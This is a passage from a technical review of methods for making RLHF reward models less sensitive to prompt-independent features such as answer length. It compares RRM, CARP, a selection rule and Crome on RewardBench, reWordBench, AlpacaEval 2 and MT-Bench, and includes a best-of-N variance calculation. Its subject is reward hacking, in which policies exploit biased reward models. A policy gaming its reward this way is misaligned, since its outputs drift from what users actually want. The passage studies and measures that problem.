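Many reward models now do far better on RewardBench than any in the table. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters at 93.1% on average and 88.4% on chat-hard. The best result of Mao and colleagues, with a base model of the same size, was 82% on average and 59% on chat-hard. That average is about what ordinary training reached in the studies of RRM and CARP, though with a different base model. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, moving from SHP to the mixed data improved ordinary training about as much as their method did, so the choice of training data can evidently make as much difference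 as the method.

A method that corrects the faults of a weak reward model may improve a strong one only slightly. Nobody seems to have applied RRM, CARP or the selection rule to training that reaches 90% or more on RewardBench. The benchmark would also be a poor test of the result, because scores above 93% have little room to rise and some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful labels. The method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* scored 93.6%, only half a point above the Skywork model.

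### Two further tests

RewardBench 2 is harder and suits the question better, because items like the one about the atomic bomb require the reward model to compare each response with the prompt. None of the three methods appears to have a published result on it. Lu and colleagues used 200 of its pairs to examine their decoder but tested the reward models on the original RewardBench.

reWordBench measures something else, whether a reward model's rankings survive edits to RewardBench items that should not affect them. Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild it with help from its developers, who had not yet released it, and then tested RRM and their own method, Crome, on 23 kinds of change. The figures below are for models that read both responses together, with Gemma-3-27B as Crome's editor.

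| | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

RRM's lead over ordinary training grows from 1.9 points on the original items to 4.7 on the altered ones. Its rankings therefore depend less on surface details, as one would expect if training on responses borrowed from other prompts had weakened response-only preferences. All three models still lose more than 17 points when items are altered in ways that should make no difference.

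This is evidence that the reward model is more stable, but a model can be stable without using the prompt. A model that judged only the response, using features that rewording doesn't change, could also do well on reWordBench. Contrast Instructions and RMGAP would test use of the prompt directly, but there appear to be no published results on either for RRM, CARP or the selection rule. For now, the claim that these methods make reward models use the prompt more rests mainly on chat-hard and on CARP's results with answers that drift off topic.

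### Why best-of-N magnifies the prompt-free part

A preference that has a small effect on pair accuracy can have a larger one when a system picks the best of many responses. Suppose that the responses a policy writes to one prompt have rewards of the form $r = c + i$. The prompt-free part $c$ and the prompt-related part $i$ are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The variance of $r$ is $4+1=5$. Given a response's total reward, the expected value of each part is proportional to its share of the variance:

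$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid r] = \tfrac45\,r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[i \mid r] = \tfrac15\,r.$$

The prompt-free part of the reward accounts for 80% of the winning response's advantage over an average response, however many responses the policy writes. Its standard deviation is only twice that of the prompt-dependent part, but each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so the prompt-free part contributes four times as much.

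The highest of 8 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 64 lies 2.34 above it. The table shows how this affects the prompt-related reward of the winning response. The accuracy column gives the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response with the higher prompt-related reward.

| Standard deviation of prompt-free part | Accuracy on pairs | Winner's prompt-related reward, best of 8 | Best of 64 |
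|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0.64 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.42 | 2.34 |

Halving the spread of the prompt-free part raises accuracy by 10 points and the winner's prompt-related reward by 58%. It also makes further sampling more useful, as going from 8 responses to 64 adds 0.65 to that reward in the second row, compared with 0.41 in the first.

The prompt-free part of the reward could be less useful for comparing one policy's answers to the same prompt than it is across a whole dataset, because those answers are usually all fluent and may differ mainly in length and style. The calculation doesn't show that the prompt-free part is an error.

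### What happened to the policies

All three groups measured policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Each cell gives the length-adjusted win rate, then the unadjusted one, both in percent. "DPO" means the reward model picked the best and worst of several responses, and the policy then trained on those pairs with direct preference optimisation.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Study's own method |
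|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Best of 4 | 33.2, 42.5 | 35.3, 38.4 | 38.5, 45.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | Best of 32 | 35.8, 45.1 | 41.1, 44.9 | 44.7, 48.3 |
| Mao and colleagues | DPO | 30.5, 38.8 | 39.5, 40.9 | 40.6, 42.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Best of 8 | 36.9, 50.1 | 47.7, 53.2 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Best of 64 | 40.5, 57.6 | 62.8, 63.0 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | DPO | 33.5, 41.1 | 52.5, 43.3 | – |
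| Lu and colleagues | Best of 8 | 48.3, 41.0 | – | 49.9, 41.0 |

The first two groups found large improvements in the adjusted rate. As in the calculation, sampling more responses helped more with the corrected reward models. Going from 8 to 64 responses raised the adjusted rate by 3.7 points with ordinary training and by 15.1 points with RRM. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, going from 4 to 32 responses raised it by 2.6 points with ordinary training, 5.8 with RRM and 6.2 with their own method.

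Much of the improvement may come from shorter answers. With best-of-8, the average answer fell from 3,072 characters under the ordinary reward model to 1,770 under RRM. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with ODIN, which corrects only for length. That policy's adjusted rate was 48.3%, so correcting for length alone achieved 78% of RRM's gain over ordinary training in the DPO experiment. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a language model marks out of 10, ODIN scored 8.39, RRM 8.31 and ordinary training 7.27.

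The unadjusted win rates suggest that length explains only part of the improvement. Before the adjustment, ODIN's policy won less often than the ordinary one (37.1% against 41.1%), while RRM's won more often despite its shorter answers. The selection rule also raised the unadjusted rate in all three uses. Without the tied pairs, RRM's adjusted rate was 51.7% and its MT-Bench score rose slightly to 8.44, so nearly all of its benefit came from the comparisons between a prompt's own responses and borrowed ones.

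The selection rule's lead over RRM is clearest in best-of-N, where the adjusted rate was 3 or 4 points higher. After DPO, the lead was only 1.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2 across three runs, so it could easily be noise. On the first turn of MT-Bench, ordinary training scored 7.83, RRM 8.35 and the selection rule 8.44, and the last two are too close to separate. On the second turn, the scores were 6.51, 7.46 and 8.03, so the selection rule's lead over RRM is more convincing there. Mao and colleagues trained all these reward models on SHP, so the selection rule's effect on policies is unknown when the reward model has better data.

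With CARP, the adjusted win rate rose by only 1.6 points and the average answer shrank from 1,667 characters to 1,611. The unadjusted win rate is 40.99% in both rows of the published table, which is either a coincidence or a copying error. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a single win rate is uncertain by more than a point, and Lu and colleagues give no results from repeated runs. The ordinary reward model already chose fairly short answers, so there was less to correct.

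A best-of-N comparison by Srivastava and colleagues casts some doubt on how widely RRM's policy gains apply. They used all 2,985 RewardBench prompts and had GPT-4 compare the answers that different reward models chose. With 32 candidates per prompt, Crome's choice beat the ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and lost in 22%, and its win and loss rates against RRM's choice were the same. If RRM had chosen much better answers than the ordinary model, Crome's lead over RRM should have been smaller. Win rates against a common rival are only a rough way to compare two models, however, and the study did not adjust GPT-4's judgements for length, which would put RRM's shorter answers at a disadvantage. Nearly half of the prompts also concern reasoning, where RRM's effect on accuracy was erratic, whereas AlpacaEval 2 consists of general instructions.

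The policy tests are not fully independent of RewardBench either, because RewardBench includes material from AlpacaEval. Language models also judged all of these policies. These judges have their own style preferences, and the length adjustment corrects for only one of them.
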